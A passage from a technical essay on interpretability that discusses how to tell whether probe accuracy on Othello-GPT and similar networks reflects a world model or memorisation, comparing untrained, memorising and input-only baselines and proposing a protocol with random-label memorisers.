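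The test therefore rules out verbatim storage as the explanation for legal play, but not partial rules of thumb, because removing games that open with C5 removes hardly any local situations. Random games nearly always fill the whole board, so a player moves to C5 later in nearly all the remaining games. A rule about A4, B4 and C4 learned from those games would work just as well after a C5 opening. A stricter test would hold out local patterns, for instance by removing every training game in which a player traps discs along a particular line.

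Counting illegal top predictions is also a lenient measure. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Legal moves are much harder to pick by chance in Othello, where the untrained network's error rate is 93 per cent. But even in Othello, a network's top prediction can be legal when the network represents much of the board incorrectly.

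*From States to Dynamics* uses a stricter measure, the total probability that the network assigns to illegal moves. For the network trained on random games, this probability rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58. Rules of thumb that fail in unusual positions would produce such errors, but so would a good board representation with a few wrong squares.

The test with missing openings also doesn't show what information the probe uses. It measures the network's predictions, while a probe's score depends on the activations at one layer. The network could predict legal moves using information that the probe doesn't detect, and its later layers could make no use of the information that the probe does detect.

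For the network trained on random games, a world model is still the most likely explanation. The best probe evidence is that a linear probe gets about 99 per cent of squares right on new games. Garg's boosted decision trees, which are more flexible than a linear classifier, get only about 81 per cent right from disc placement alone, but that is a much harder baseline to beat than an untrained network.

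### When an untrained network is the right comparison

The difference between the trained and untrained scores measures the total effect of training on what a probe can read. This is the right quantity for a claim about training itself, such as the claim that training made the Othello board easier to read at layer 7. That claim is true whether the improvement came from a world model, better embeddings or a large collection of local rules.

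The two networks should then differ only in the training that the claim is about. If a researcher wants to know what training on one task added to a network that started with GloVe vectors, the untrained copy should have the same vectors. Otherwise the difference also includes GloVe's contribution, which was as much as 23.6 points in the experiments by Ravichander and colleagues.

Sometimes a researcher only wants to use a network's activations as input to another program. Ravichander and colleagues point out that a probe can show what information is available for this use, regardless of how it got there. The probe's score on an untrained network then shows how much of that information the researcher could get without training the network.

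## What a probe reads from a model that memorises

A network that has trained on the same games but only memorised them is a stronger comparison than an untrained one, because it shares many of the side effects of training. A probe's score on the memorising network depends on how that network stores the games.

### A definition of memorising

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that image classifiers can fit random labels perfectly with the same training settings used for real labels. The labels stay the same on every pass through the data, so a network can memorise each image's label, but this doesn't help it predict the labels of new images.

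The same idea applies to sequences. Call the moves of a game up to some point a history. A network's loss on a history is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the move that actually came next. Let L_train be its average loss on histories from its training data, L_new its average loss on other histories, and L₀ the loss of a simple predictor that knows only the move number. The share of the network's advantage that carries over to new histories is

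G = (L₀ − L_new) / (L₀ − L_train).

A model that only memorises has a training loss close to the lowest possible and a G of zero or less. G can be negative because such a model may be confidently wrong about new games. A model that does equally well on old and new histories has a G of 1, and values between 0 and 1 indicate a mixture of memorising and generalising.

In random Othello games, the training loss can also show that a network has memorised moves. If ten moves are legal and equally likely, even a network that tracks the board perfectly has an average loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. A network with a much lower loss on its training games must have memorised some of the randomly chosen moves.

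This definition covers only the network's predictions. Two networks with the same losses can have very different activations, so a probe may score well on one and badly on the other.

### Tables, stored sequences and mixtures

The simplest memorising model is an exact table, with one entry per history and no rule connecting the entries. To probe it, a researcher would have to give each entry a vector, or code, and could choose these codes at random. *Representation in large language models* (2025) considers such a table an implausible account of Othello-GPT because of the test with missing openings.

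A network that stores sequences can't keep its entries completely separate, because every history passes through the same weights. In Othello-GPT, the activation after a move depends only on the moves so far, so two games with the same first 20 moves have identical activations for all 20. After the games diverge, the network still starts from the same vector whenever both have the same move on the same turn.

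Memorising also puts little pressure on a network to discard the moves, because they distinguish one training game from another. A linear probe labels about 73 per cent of squares correctly on an untrained Othello-GPT. On a memorising network with the same architecture, a probe would probably score at least about as well, far above its score on a table with random codes.

Many large networks memorise some sequences and generalise on others. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that language models played decently in positions similar to ones they had probably seen in training. In unfamiliar positions, the base models chose moves roughly at random and made many more illegal ones. But the study had no access to the training data, and the unfamiliar positions also differed in material and tactics, so they may simply have been harder.

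Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Pythia 1B that separated memorised from non-memorised words with 99.9 per cent accuracy. Most of the labels came from a threshold on a single neuron, so the probes mainly learned to reproduce that neuron's output. On 10,000 words that Slonski labelled by hand, the best neuron in one layer reached 99 per cent, but Slonski picked it from thousands of neurons using the same words, which may have inflated its score. The experiment doesn't establish that Pythia 1B has separate mechanisms for memorised and non-memorised text, although it does recite some famous texts and not others.

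### What the probe would score

Suppose that each history has its own random code, independent of all the others. Let c be the code of a history that is new to the probe, y the true label of one square and g the fitted probe. The code and everything the probe learned from other codes are independent of y, so

P(g(c) = y) = Σₖ P(g(c) = k) P(y = k) ≤ maxₖ P(y = k).

The right-hand side is the majority rate, the frequency of the square's most common label. No probe, however large, can exceed it, even if the network predicts every training game perfectly. This rate averages roughly half over an Othello board. If the code also contains the move number, the limit rises to about the 61.8 per cent that Nanda and colleagues obtained from the move number and square alone.

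The limit no longer holds if histories with a shared opening have similar codes. Suppose two games are identical up to their last move, and each last move changes three squares by placing one disc and flipping two. The two final boards then differ in at most six squares, so they agree on at least 58 of 64, or about 91 per cent.

A probe that finds the most similar code in its training data and copies its labels would therefore score at least 91 per cent on this pair. It can do better by using more neighbours. Suppose its training data contains many games that share the opening but have different last moves, and fewer than half of these moves change any given square. Taking the majority label for each square then gives the board before the last move, which is wrong on only three squares, so the probe scores 95 per cent. It can reach these scores even if the network has computed nothing about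 the board.

Copying becomes less accurate the earlier the two games diverge. If they diverge k moves before the end and every move changes three squares, their boards must agree on at least 64 − 6k squares. That is 81 per cent of the board for two moves, 72 for three and 62.5 for four. Random Othello games seldom share more than a short opening, so copying can't explain a high score in the middle of a random game. It is more of a concern with expert games, which often follow the same openings for longer, and with small games, which have few possible histories.

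It also matters when a study splits its data by position rather than by game. The position one move earlier in the same game has the same colours on 61 of 64 squares. If discs are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead, every disc changes its label after each move, but the position two moves earlier matches on at least 58 squares.

Unlike a nearest-neighbour probe, a linear probe can memorise labels for only a limited number of random codes, so it can copy only if there are few openings or their codes follow a pattern.

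Scoring probes on whole boards exposes copying. Two different last moves put discs on different squares, so the final boards always differ on at least those two squares. A probe that copies one neighbour can therefore get 91 per cent of squares right without getting any complete board right. Its accuracy would also be very low on the squares that the last move changed, while a probe on a network that tracks the board should get most of them right.

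### Four test conditions

A sequence can be in the training data of the network, the probe, both or neither. The table shows what a probe would score in each case on three idealised models. The scores assume that the exact table returns the same default code for every history without an entry.

| In the network's training? | In the probe's training? | Exact table with random codes | Stored games, similar codes for shared openings | Network that computes the board |
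|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | As high as the probe's capacity allows | As high as the probe's capacity allows | High |
| Yes | No | Majority rate | High close to a shared opening | High |
| No | Yes | Majority rate | As high as the probe's capacity allows | High |
| No | No | Majority rate | Lower the earlier the games part | High |

If both the network and the probe were trained on the test sequences, a high score could come from either one having memorised them. This condition is useful mainly as a check on the probe. If the probe can't fit even these labels, it may be too weak to find the board in other conditions.

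When the network has trained on the test sequences but the probe has not, the score shows whether the network's activations for stored games vary consistently with the board state. Random codes fail this test. But a network could pass it by storing a description of the board with each training game, even if it couldn't work out the board in a new game.

Testing the probe on sequences that were in its training data but not the network's measures how much the probe itself has memorised. The network can't have stored these sequences, so if the probe scores higher on them than on sequences new to both, the probe must have memorised some of their labels.

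A claim that the network computes the state should be tested on sequences new to both the network and the probe. Subtracting the probe's accuracy on these sequences from its accuracy on sequences new only to the probe estimates how much the network's memorisation contributes. Both scores should come from one probe, fitted on a mixture of sequences the network trained on and sequences it didn't. A probe fitted only on memorised sequences might fail on new ones just because the network represents them differently.

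*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) fits many of its chess probes on 50,000 games from the network's own training data, while *MetaOthello* samples its probe games independently of the training data. The choice of games may matter little for the chess networks, which were trained for only three passes through their data and so had little chance to memorise whole games. The networks in *MetaOthello* were trained for 250 passes, so using independent games was a sensible precaution.

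Even a sequence outside the training data can have a close relative in it. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, where a board can have up to eight versions that differ only by rotation or reflection. If a researcher randomly puts 80 per cent of boards in the training set, the probability that all seven relatives of a test board are missing from it is

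0.2⁷ ≈ 1 in 78,000.

The study found about the same accuracy on training and held-out boards, which is evidence against verbatim storage. But a network that stored its training boards and recognised their rotations could produce the same result.

Othello's starting position also has symmetries that turn any of the four first moves into any other, so every game that opens with C5 has mirror images that open with D6, E3 and F4. When Li and colleagues removed all the C5 games, a mirror image of every removed position could still arise from the other three openings. These mirror images help only a network that has learned the symmetry, because it receives the moves as arbitrary words with no geometry.

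### Networks trained on wrong labels

The best direct evidence about memorising networks comes from image classifiers. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy randomly relabelled some of the training images and trained most of their networks to fit nearly all the labels, right or wrong. They then probed each layer and tested the probes on new images with true labels.

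Their main probe finds, for each class, the subspace spanned by the directions that account for 99 per cent of the variance in the layer's activations. It then assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's activation.

The table shows the percentage of new images classified correctly when 80 per cent of the training images had received a random label. The probe learned from the same wrong labels as the network. The probe's figures are calculated by applying the paper's relative gains to the networks' accuracies.

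| Network | Images | Network's own answers | Probe on the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Handwritten digits | 32.1 | 83.4 |
| Convolutional | Clothing | 25.6 | 73.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Objects, 10 classes | 20.0 | 43.9 |
| AlexNet | Objects, 100 classes | 3.4 | 5.0 |

The probe can beat the network because the wrong labels partly cancel out. About 28 per cent of the images of a 3 still have the label 3, some of them by luck, while each of the other nine labels appears on about 8 per cent. A probe that is too simple to fit each wrong label separately can therefore find the right class. This works only if images of the same class still have similar activations, even though the network has learned to give them different labels.

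Ketha and Ramaswamy also trained networks on completely random labels, then fitted the probe using the true labels. The networks' own accuracy on new images was at chance. The probe still scored 95 per cent on digits and 69 per cent on clothing, but only 4 per cent on objects from 100 classes.

These networks fit the definition of a pure memorising model, and neither the network nor the probe was trained on the test images. Testing on sequences new to both is therefore not enough to show that the network learned a property. If a simple function of the input can approximate the property, as with handwritten digits, a memorising network may preserve the information the probe needs.

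Comparisons with random-weight networks gave mixed results. When the probe learned from the corrupted labels, it sometimes did better on networks with random weights than on memorising ones, for example on digits with 80 per cent corruption and on clothing with 100 per cent. When it learned from true labels, it did better on every memorising network than on its random counterpart for at least one layer. This is a lenient standard, since in a network with several layers one could come out ahead by luck. But if training on noise had destroyed the class structure, the random networks should have come out ahead much more consistently.

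The study also includes a case where only the probe memorises. The researchers trained AlexNet on true labels, then fitted the probe with corrupted ones. The probe reproduced the corrupted training labels with high accuracy. Each class had only 500 images, while some layers had 4,096 entries. A subspace fitted to so few images can pass very close to each of them, so the probe's success is probably weak evidence about the network.

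*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) helps explain how a network can learn something general from noise. The paper considers inputs that follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σₓ, and first-layer weights that start with no preferred direction. After training on random labels, the weight vectors have a covariance matrix Σ_w that is aligned with Σₓ, meaning that every eigenspace of Σₓ lies inside an eigenspace of Σ_w. The proof uses symmetry: neither the labels nor the starting weights favour any direction, so any preferred direction in the trained weights must come from the inputs.

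Maennel and colleagues used the alignment result to set the starting weights of three convolutional layers from the statistics of the images alone, then trained the network on real labels. After 100 training steps, accuracy on new images was 40 per cent, against 31 per cent from ordinary random weights. The weights set from image statistics worked as well as the first three layers of a network trained on random labels. After 1,000 steps, their advantage over ordinary random weights had shrunk to 56 against 53 per cent.

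In some networks, however, training on random labels left many neurons in the later layers that responded to few new images, which slowed learning on the next task. A memorising network may therefore be a strong comparison in its early layers but a weak one in its late layers, so researchers should compare it with the real network layer by layer. This is an extrapolation, because the study measured how fast networks learned rather than what probes could read.

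Alignment also occurs when networks train on real labels, so a memorising model and a network that generalises would both have it, while an untrained network lacks it. If alignment raises a probe's score, comparing the generalising network with a memorising model removes that effect, which a comparison with an untrained network can't do.

### Stored facts that a probe cannot read

A network can also store a fact perfectly without a probe being able to read it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences giving the person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. In the simplest version, every person had one biography and the sentences always came in the same order.

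A language model with 124 million parameters learned these texts almost perfectly, predicting the first word or word piece of each fact with more than 99 per cent accuracy. The researchers then trained it to answer questions about half the people and tested it on the other half, whose biographies it had also memorised. It answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly on average. Most of its correct answers were dates of birth, which directly followed the name in every biography. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes through the data, also failed.

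Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find where in the text each fact became readable. They fitted a linear classifier to the last layer, plus a small adjustment to the embeddings, and tried to predict each fact from several points. After the person's name, the probe for the employer was about as accurate as always guessing the same employer, which is right 1.5 per cent of the time. In the sentence before the one about the employer, which gave the person's subject of study, its accuracy was still only 2.4 per cent. At the word just before the employer, it rose to 99.5 per cent. The model had apparently learned to retrieve the employer from the whole preceding text rather than from the name.

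When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, the probe's accuracy in identifying the employer before any of the six facts had appeared rose to 99.9 per cent. Accuracy on questions about the other half of the people rose to 96.6 per cent. Both models had stored the facts, but training on varied texts had led the second to link them to the person's name.

A probe's score on a memorising model can range from the majority rate to nearly 100 per cent, depending on the training data and on where in the sequence the researcher probes. A low score on one memorising model therefore doesn't show that probes would score low on all of them.

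The moves of an Othello game determine the board, whereas an invented person's name in the biographies doesn't determine their employer. A probe on a memorising Othello network that preserves the moves should therefore score well above the majority rate, even if the network never stores a board. The training games may also reach the same position through different orders of moves, much as the varied biographies repeated the same facts in different orders. That could lead the network to produce similar activations for identical boards, although the biography experiments don't test this.

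## How to build a memorising model for comparison

A probe can score very differently on two networks that have both memorised their training games, so a study has to specify how it built its memorising model. Othello has no standard one. Li et al. and Nanda et al. used untrained networks and simple guesses as baselines for their probes, and no board-game study published by October 2026 appears to have used a memorising model for this purpose. Any protocol for Othello is therefore a proposal, combining controls that researchers have used elsewhere.

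### Four constructions

The simplest memorising model needs no training. The researcher gives each game history a vector of 512 random numbers and fits the probe to those vectors. A random number generator seeded with the history returns the same vector every time, so the researcher doesn't need to store a table of them. On new games, no probe can beat the majority rate except by luck. A score too high to be luck would mean there was an error, such as the same histories appearing in both the probe's training and test data. The random vectors are mainly a check on the probe and the data split. They are a poor stand-in for a trained transformer, in which games with a common opening can have similar activations.

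A slightly better table uses shared openings. For each test history, a program finds the stored game with the longest matching opening and copies that game's board at the same move number. The program's accuracy shows how much of a probe's score could come from copying.

A network that sees only the last few moves can be used to test a different explanation for the probe's accuracy, that the probe reads the board from recent play. It isn't a pure memoriser, because recent moves help in new games too. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) includes a model of this kind, a transformer that can attend only to the last 50 tokens. It did worse than the same transformer with access to the full game, especially with small and medium-sized training sets.

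A limited attention window doesn't completely cut off earlier moves. If the window is w moves long, a first-layer activation depends on the last w moves. The second layer combines w of these activations, and the oldest of them already contains moves from further back. After L layers, an activation can depend on the last

L(w − 1) + 1

moves. With eight layers and a window of four, that is 25 moves, nearly half a game. For a strict limit, the researcher should give the network only the last four moves and the move number. No probe on its activations can then do better than the best possible prediction from that information.

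The third option is to train the same architecture on a small number of games until it reproduces them and fails on new ones. This is closest to what people usually mean when they suggest that a network has memorised its games. The network is still trained to predict the next move, but on so few games that it doesn't need to learn the rules. Because every move in those games is legal, working out the state of the board would still help it, and it may partly do so.

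The fourth option removes that incentive. The network receives real game histories, but after each one it has to predict a randomly chosen square, fixed for that history, instead of the next move. The real move is still the next input. Because the square is unrelated to the position, knowing the board doesn't help predict it, and the network can fit its training data only by recognising individual histories. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* trained image classifiers to fit random labels, and this option adapts that experiment to sequences.

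| Construction | What it shares with Othello-GPT | What it lacks | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random table | Length of the activation | Any similarity between histories | The probe memorises, or the data split leaks |
| Last few moves | Architecture, real task | Earlier moves | The probe reads recent play |
| Few games | Architecture, real task | Variety of games | The network stores its training games |
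| Random labels | Architecture, real histories | Any use for the board | The probe reads what a network keeps in order to tell histories apart |

Random labels suit Othello particularly well because the next move in a random game is already a random choice among the legal moves. A network trained on legal moves and one trained on random squares can train on the same game histories and predict the same kind of target, but only the first network's targets depend on the board.

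The results in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* are a good reason to probe networks that have fitted random labels. A probe scored 95 per cent on a network trained entirely on random labels, and anyone who credits a high probe score on an ordinary digit classifier to what it learned about digits would first have to explain that result. The paper quotes early work on linear probes by Alain and Bengio, who avoided such networks because they expected the measurements to be "entirely meaningless".

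### Controls from other tasks

Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, used random targets to study how a small transformer learns to add. The network had 701,000 parameters and received pairs of numbers between 0 and 127 in binary. They trained it on 12,288 of the 16,384 possible pairs and held out the other 4,096. For the control, they kept the inputs and replaced each eight-bit sum with eight random bits.

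The network learned addition in fewer than 50 passes through the data and multiplication in about 250, and did almost equally well on the held-out pairs. When trained on random outputs, it needed 1,000 passes to reproduce an average of 87.8 per cent of its training answers over five runs, and its accuracy on held-out pairs did not rise. Maltoni and Ferrara conclude that the network must have found a way to compute sums, since memorising them would have been much harder.

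The random answers amount to 12,288 × 8 = 98,304 bits, or 0.14 bits per parameter. Transformers can store several times as much per parameter, so lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the slow progress. The network was trained with dropout, which tends to make memorising harder. A researcher who wants a memorising model should turn dropout off in both that model and the network it is compared with.

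*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) shuffles targets to test what a network represents. The network has to answer questions about a few slowly changing quantities mixed with a more variable distraction. A linear function of the input can recover these quantities with an R² of about 0.85, so if they are missing from the network's state, the cause is the training, not the data. Shuffling the answers removes the link between the quantities and the target but leaves the data, optimiser and probe unchanged. The study also found that if the output could draw on either of two parts of the network's state, the network could keep the quantities in one part and the distraction in the other. A probe on only the second part would miss the quantities, which is a reason to probe every layer of an Othello network.

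*Recovered or Memorized?* (Francisco, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained network with a memoriser. The network, TD-MPC2, learns to predict how a pendulum responds to a motor. The memoriser is a table of past observations. It finds the stored observation closest to the current one, uses the stored output as its prediction, then repeats the search from that prediction. A second version searches compressed versions of the observations. The other two baselines are an untrained copy of the network and a prediction that the pendulum doesn't move.

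A predicted path scores 1 if it matches the simulator exactly and 0 if it is as wrong as predicting no movement. The researchers used one part of the data to pick the strongest of the four baselines, then compared that baseline with the trained network on the rest. They did this for seven versions of the network, with five random seeds each. The table gives their results.

| Steps predicted | Standard network | Strongest baseline | Difference (95% interval) | Versions significantly above baseline |
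|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.47 (memoriser) | 0.14 (0.07 to 0.20) | 2 of 7 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.28 (memoriser) | 0.30 (0.22 to 0.38) | 6 of 7 |
| 25 | −0.01 | 0 (no movement) | −0.01 (−0.32 to 0.29) | 0 of 7 |

A memoriser was a stronger baseline than the untrained network at five and ten steps. A study that used only the untrained network would have overstated how much of the trained network's score memorisation could not explain.

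The comparison may still favour the trained network. The memoriser could search only a quarter of the replay buffer, the store of past experience on which such networks normally train. The researchers scored both models on the other three-quarters, so the trained network may have already trained on the test sequences. A fair test would use sequences held out from both models.

Francisco and colleagues scored predicted paths rather than a probe's accuracy, so their results don't show how accurate a probe would be on a memoriser. They also changed the trained network's internal state and compared its response with the simulator's. At ten steps, all seven versions did worse on average than predicting no response, including the six that had significantly beaten the memoriser.

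### How many games a network can memorise

Othello-GPT trained on 20 million games, far more than it could memorise. Storing a random target chosen from 60 squares takes log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits. A full game has 59 histories that need a target, so storing its targets takes about 348 bits. Storing the targets for 20 million games would take about 7 billion bits, or 275 bits for each of Othello-GPT's 25.3 million parameters.

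Three studies help estimate how much a transformer can memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained models on random sequences of increasing total length and defined each model's capacity as the most it stored. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) had a two-layer transformer learn a random value for each pair of integers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured how many random labels small transformers could store. The last column of the table applies their figures to Othello-GPT.

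| Study | Bits per parameter | Games with random targets |
|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78–0.83 | 57,000–60,000 |
| *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* | 2.9 | 211,000 |
| *How much do language models memorize?* | 3.5–3.6 | 254,000–261,000 |

The lowest estimate is probably the safest for this purpose, because it comes from random labels. It may be a little too low, since it is based on what each network had stored at the end of training rather than at its best point.

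A network with only its embeddings trained, and random weights in its layers, would take less compute to train than a fully trained one, but it memorises too little. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, such a network memorised only 5 per cent of its training examples, while a fully trained one memorised 80 per cent.

### A protocol for Othello

The protocol trains two networks on the same game histories, a memoriser with random targets and a partner with legal moves as targets. The accuracy thresholds and the numbers of games and runs are illustrative.

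1. Choose the labels, the probe and the score before training either network. The labels should be mine, yours and empty. A linear probe for black, white and empty does no better than disc placement even on Othello-GPT, so it leaves little room for a difference. The score should include separate figures for discs that have changed colour since a player placed them and for whole boards.
2. Generate random games and split them by their first four moves. There are 244 legal sequences of four moves, which form 61 sets of four mirror images. Keep each set together, and assign 41 sets to training the networks, 10 to fitting the probe and 10 to testing.
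3. Take 20,000 games from the sets for training the networks. For each distinct history, pick one legal move at random as the partner's target. Then shuffle these targets among histories of the same length to get the memoriser's targets.
4. Train two copies of Othello-GPT's architecture from the same starting weights, with the games in the same order and dropout turned off. Save both networks at regular intervals, and stop each one when it gets 99 per cent of its training targets right.
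5. Test both networks on games with new openings. The memoriser should predict shuffled targets no better than a guess based on the move number, and its top choice should be legal no more often than a shuffled target is. The partner's top choice should be legal at least 99 per cent of the time.
6. Fit the same linear probe to every layer of the memoriser, the partner and the untrained network they both started from. Use equal numbers of games from the networks' training data and from the sets reserved for the probe.
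7. Choose each network's best layer on some of the test games and score it on the others, which should be new to both the network and the probe. Start at move 15, when a test game has differed from every training game for at least a dozen moves.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 at least five times with new games, targets and starting weights, and record the difference between partner and memoriser each time.
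9. Report the average difference with a confidence interval, next to the scores of all three networks.

Step 3 must give each distinct history a single target because many games share an opening. If the history C5, C6 had a different random target in every game, the memoriser could not learn them all. Shuffling only among histories of equal length keeps the frequency of each target at each move number the same for both networks, so counting moves gives neither an advantage.

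In step 5, the legality of the partner's moves is a better test than its average loss. As *MetaOthello* points out, a loss of 2.0 may be perfect when many moves are legal but poor when only one is. A network that gives equal probability to seven legal moves has a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95. When only one move is legal, the loss should be close to zero.

The probe in step 6 doesn't need a huge amount of data. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games available, but their linear probes usually converged after about 100,000 training samples. The researcher should rescale the activations so that each entry has the same variance in both networks. Otherwise a penalty on large probe weights would favour the network with larger activations.

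For n pairs of networks, the confidence interval in step 9 is

d̄ ± t · s/√n,

where d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and t comes from Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that five partners beat their memorisers by 21, 24, 19, 23 and 23 percentage points. Then d̄ is 22, s is 2 and t is 2.78, so the interval is 22 ± 2.5 points.

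This interval covers differences between training runs, which a study can't estimate if it trains each network only once, as *MetaOthello* did to save computing time. Even five pairs may be too few. When Francisco and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 without data augmentation, five seeds gave an interval from −0.37 to 0.25 at five steps, which is too wide to show whether the network or the memoriser was better. The ranking test for untrained networks would take more computing time here, because it needs at least 19 memorisers to reach a p-value of 0.05 and each needs a full training run.

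### Unequal training

The memoriser will probably need many more passes through the data than the paired network needs to learn legal play. This is manageable, since 1,000 passes through 20,000 games process as many games as one pass through Othello-GPT's 20 million. But the two networks may then differ in how long they trained as well as in what they learned. Fitting noisy labels also moves a network's weights further from their starting values, according to earlier research that Ketha and Ramaswamy cite.

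The researcher can't match the two models on both training steps and training accuracy at once, but can use the saved copies from step 4 to compare them first at equal steps and then at equal accuracy. If the partner's probe score is higher in both comparisons, neither the length of training nor the fit to the training data is likely to explain the whole difference.

Some networks may fail to memorise. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained the same type of network on randomly labelled photographs with two common optimisers. It fitted 99.99 per cent of the training labels with one optimiser but only 30.21 per cent with the other. The second network would be useless as a memorising model, even though its accuracy on new images was also at chance. Researchers therefore need to report the memoriser's training accuracy as well as its failure on new games.

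The partner also has to memorise, because its target is one legal move picked at random and it can't reach 99 per cent on the training data just by knowing which moves are legal. This makes the comparison tighter, since both networks store arbitrary choices but tracking the board helps only the partner. If memorising harms the partner's play in new games, though, it will fail step 5. You could then train a second partner on a legal move redrawn on every pass, which leaves it nothing fixed to memorise. It would generalise better, but its training accuracy would be much lower than the memoriser's, so the two would no longer be matched on training fit.

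*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to measure how much each network has memorised. A second output is added to a classifier and trained to predict a fixed random label for each training example from the last layer before the ordinary output. Its accuracy shows how well that layer identifies individual examples. Penalising the network when this output predicts the random labels correctly discourages memorising during ordinary training. The same penalty might help an Othello partner learn the rules without storing its games.

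### Too few games

The protocol compares a memoriser of 20,000 games with a partner network trained on the same games. Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games, so the memoriser can't be compared with it directly. The result applies to Othello-GPT only if the partner resembles it. The partner and Othello-GPT should have similar probe scores at each layer and similarly low rates of illegal moves.

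The partner may not reach that level. Li and colleagues' championship network was trained on about 112,000 games and still chose an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time. Expert games are less varied than random ones, so a network might learn more from 20,000 random games than from 20,000 expert games, but nobody seems to have tested this.

If the partner needs more games, the obvious solution is a larger network, since capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A network ten times the size of Othello-GPT should be able to memorise 200,000 games about as easily as Othello-GPT can memorise 20,000. The researcher could also use fewer kinds of random label. With only two, each history takes one bit instead of 5.9, so the same network could store almost six times as many games. But the partner would then also need a yes-or-no target, such as whether a particular square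 is a legal move, and might learn less about the board from it.

### A memoriser that learns part of the board

A memoriser may represent some of the board even though the board doesn't help with its task. It has to distinguish histories, so it is likely to keep information about which squares players have used. Maennel and colleagues also found that training on random labels shapes a network's weights according to patterns in the inputs. The difference in step 9 therefore measures how much legal targets add to what a probe can read, which will usually be less than the total board information in the partner.

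A small difference is therefore hard to interpret, because the partner may have no world model or the memoriser may represent much of the board. Scores on discs that have changed colour can help tell these cases apart, since a record of the moves doesn't include a disc's current colour. If both networks score close to 100 per cent on such discs, the memoriser has probably computed more of the board than a pure memoriser should, and it can't serve as a baseline.

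Some training methods make this problem worse. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) trained image networks on random labels, but showed them randomly altered versions of each image and gave every version of an image the same label. Throughout the main part of the network, probes for the true classes did better than on the untrained network, while probes for the random labels did hardly better than guessing. That changed in the last part, the projector, where probes for the random labels improved and scores for the true classes dropped sharply. The network had apparently learned real features of the images in its main part and memorised the labels only in the projector.

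The equivalent in Othello would be to give all four mirror images of a game the same random targets, which would reward the memoriser for learning the board's geometry. The protocol should therefore leave out mirror images or give each one its own targets. The sharp drop in the projector is also a reason to compare the two networks at every layer, since a memoriser probed only at its last layer could look much weaker than it is.

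## What follows when a probe beats every baseline

A full comparison tests probes for the same property on the network under study, an untrained copy, a memorising model and the raw input, giving four scores. The table lists the main patterns in these scores, with "high", "middle" and "low" relative to one another. All the scores should come from sequences new to both the network and the probe.

| Studied network | Untrained | Memorising | Input-only | Conclusion |
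|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | Low | Training on the real task made the property readable |
| High | Low | Middle | Low | Part of the gain over the untrained network is a side effect of training |
| High | Low | High | Low | The score doesn't show that the real task was responsible |
| High | Middle | Low | Low | Memorising destroyed information, so the untrained network is the stronger baseline |
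| High | High | Any | Low | Random layers are enough to make the property readable |
| High | Any | Any | High | A simple function of the input explains the score |
| Middle | Low | Low | High | The activation has lost information, so conditional probing is needed |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Undecided: the labels, the probe or the layer may be wrong |

The first row is the best result a probe can give, but it rules out only the explanations that the baselines represent. A network that built most of the board from local rules and got unusual positions wrong could produce the same result.

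For Othello-GPT, the only baseline score missing is the memorising model's. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to classify each square as mine, yours or empty, and its accuracy peaked at 99.6 per cent in the seventh layer. Garg's best input-only classifier reached about 81 per cent. A probe on an untrained copy of the model reached about 73 per cent, but it used the labels black, white and empty instead.

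Nanda and colleagues also probed an untrained network and got 34 to 37 per cent accuracy. A properly fitted probe should at least match the 47 per cent from always guessing "empty", so something probably went wrong with this baseline. Researchers should check any baseline that falls below the majority rate, because a baseline that is too low makes the studied network look better than it is.

### When the memorising model scores too high or too low

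Suppose the probe scores 95 per cent on both the memorising model and the studied network. The score is then no longer evidence that the real task produced a world model, whether the memorising model computes the board state or only stores the moves. It isn't evidence against a world model either, and it doesn't affect other evidence, such as legal play in new games.

The two networks could still use the board differently. We can detect this difference by editing the activations, but not from probe scores.

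Suppose the studied network scores 95 per cent, the untrained network 73 and the memorising model 60. Ketha and Ramaswamy found this order for some image classifiers. The margin to report is the 22 points over the untrained network, rather than the 35 over the memorising model, because the untrained network is the stronger baseline.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

A probe can read a property that the rest of the network ignores. To test whether the network uses its board representation, a researcher edits the activations so that the probe reports a different board, then checks whether the predicted moves suit that board. Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with their nonlinear probe:

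1. Run the network on part of a game and use the probe to read the board B.
2. Choose one square and change its disc, for example from white to black, to get a new board B′.
3. Move the activation x in small steps towards one that the probe reads as B′. Each step is x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where L is the probe's error when the correct answer is B′ and α is the step size.
4. Let the network compute its next layer, edit that layer too, and continue to the last one.
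5. Compare the network's top N moves with the legal moves on B′, where N is the number of legal moves.

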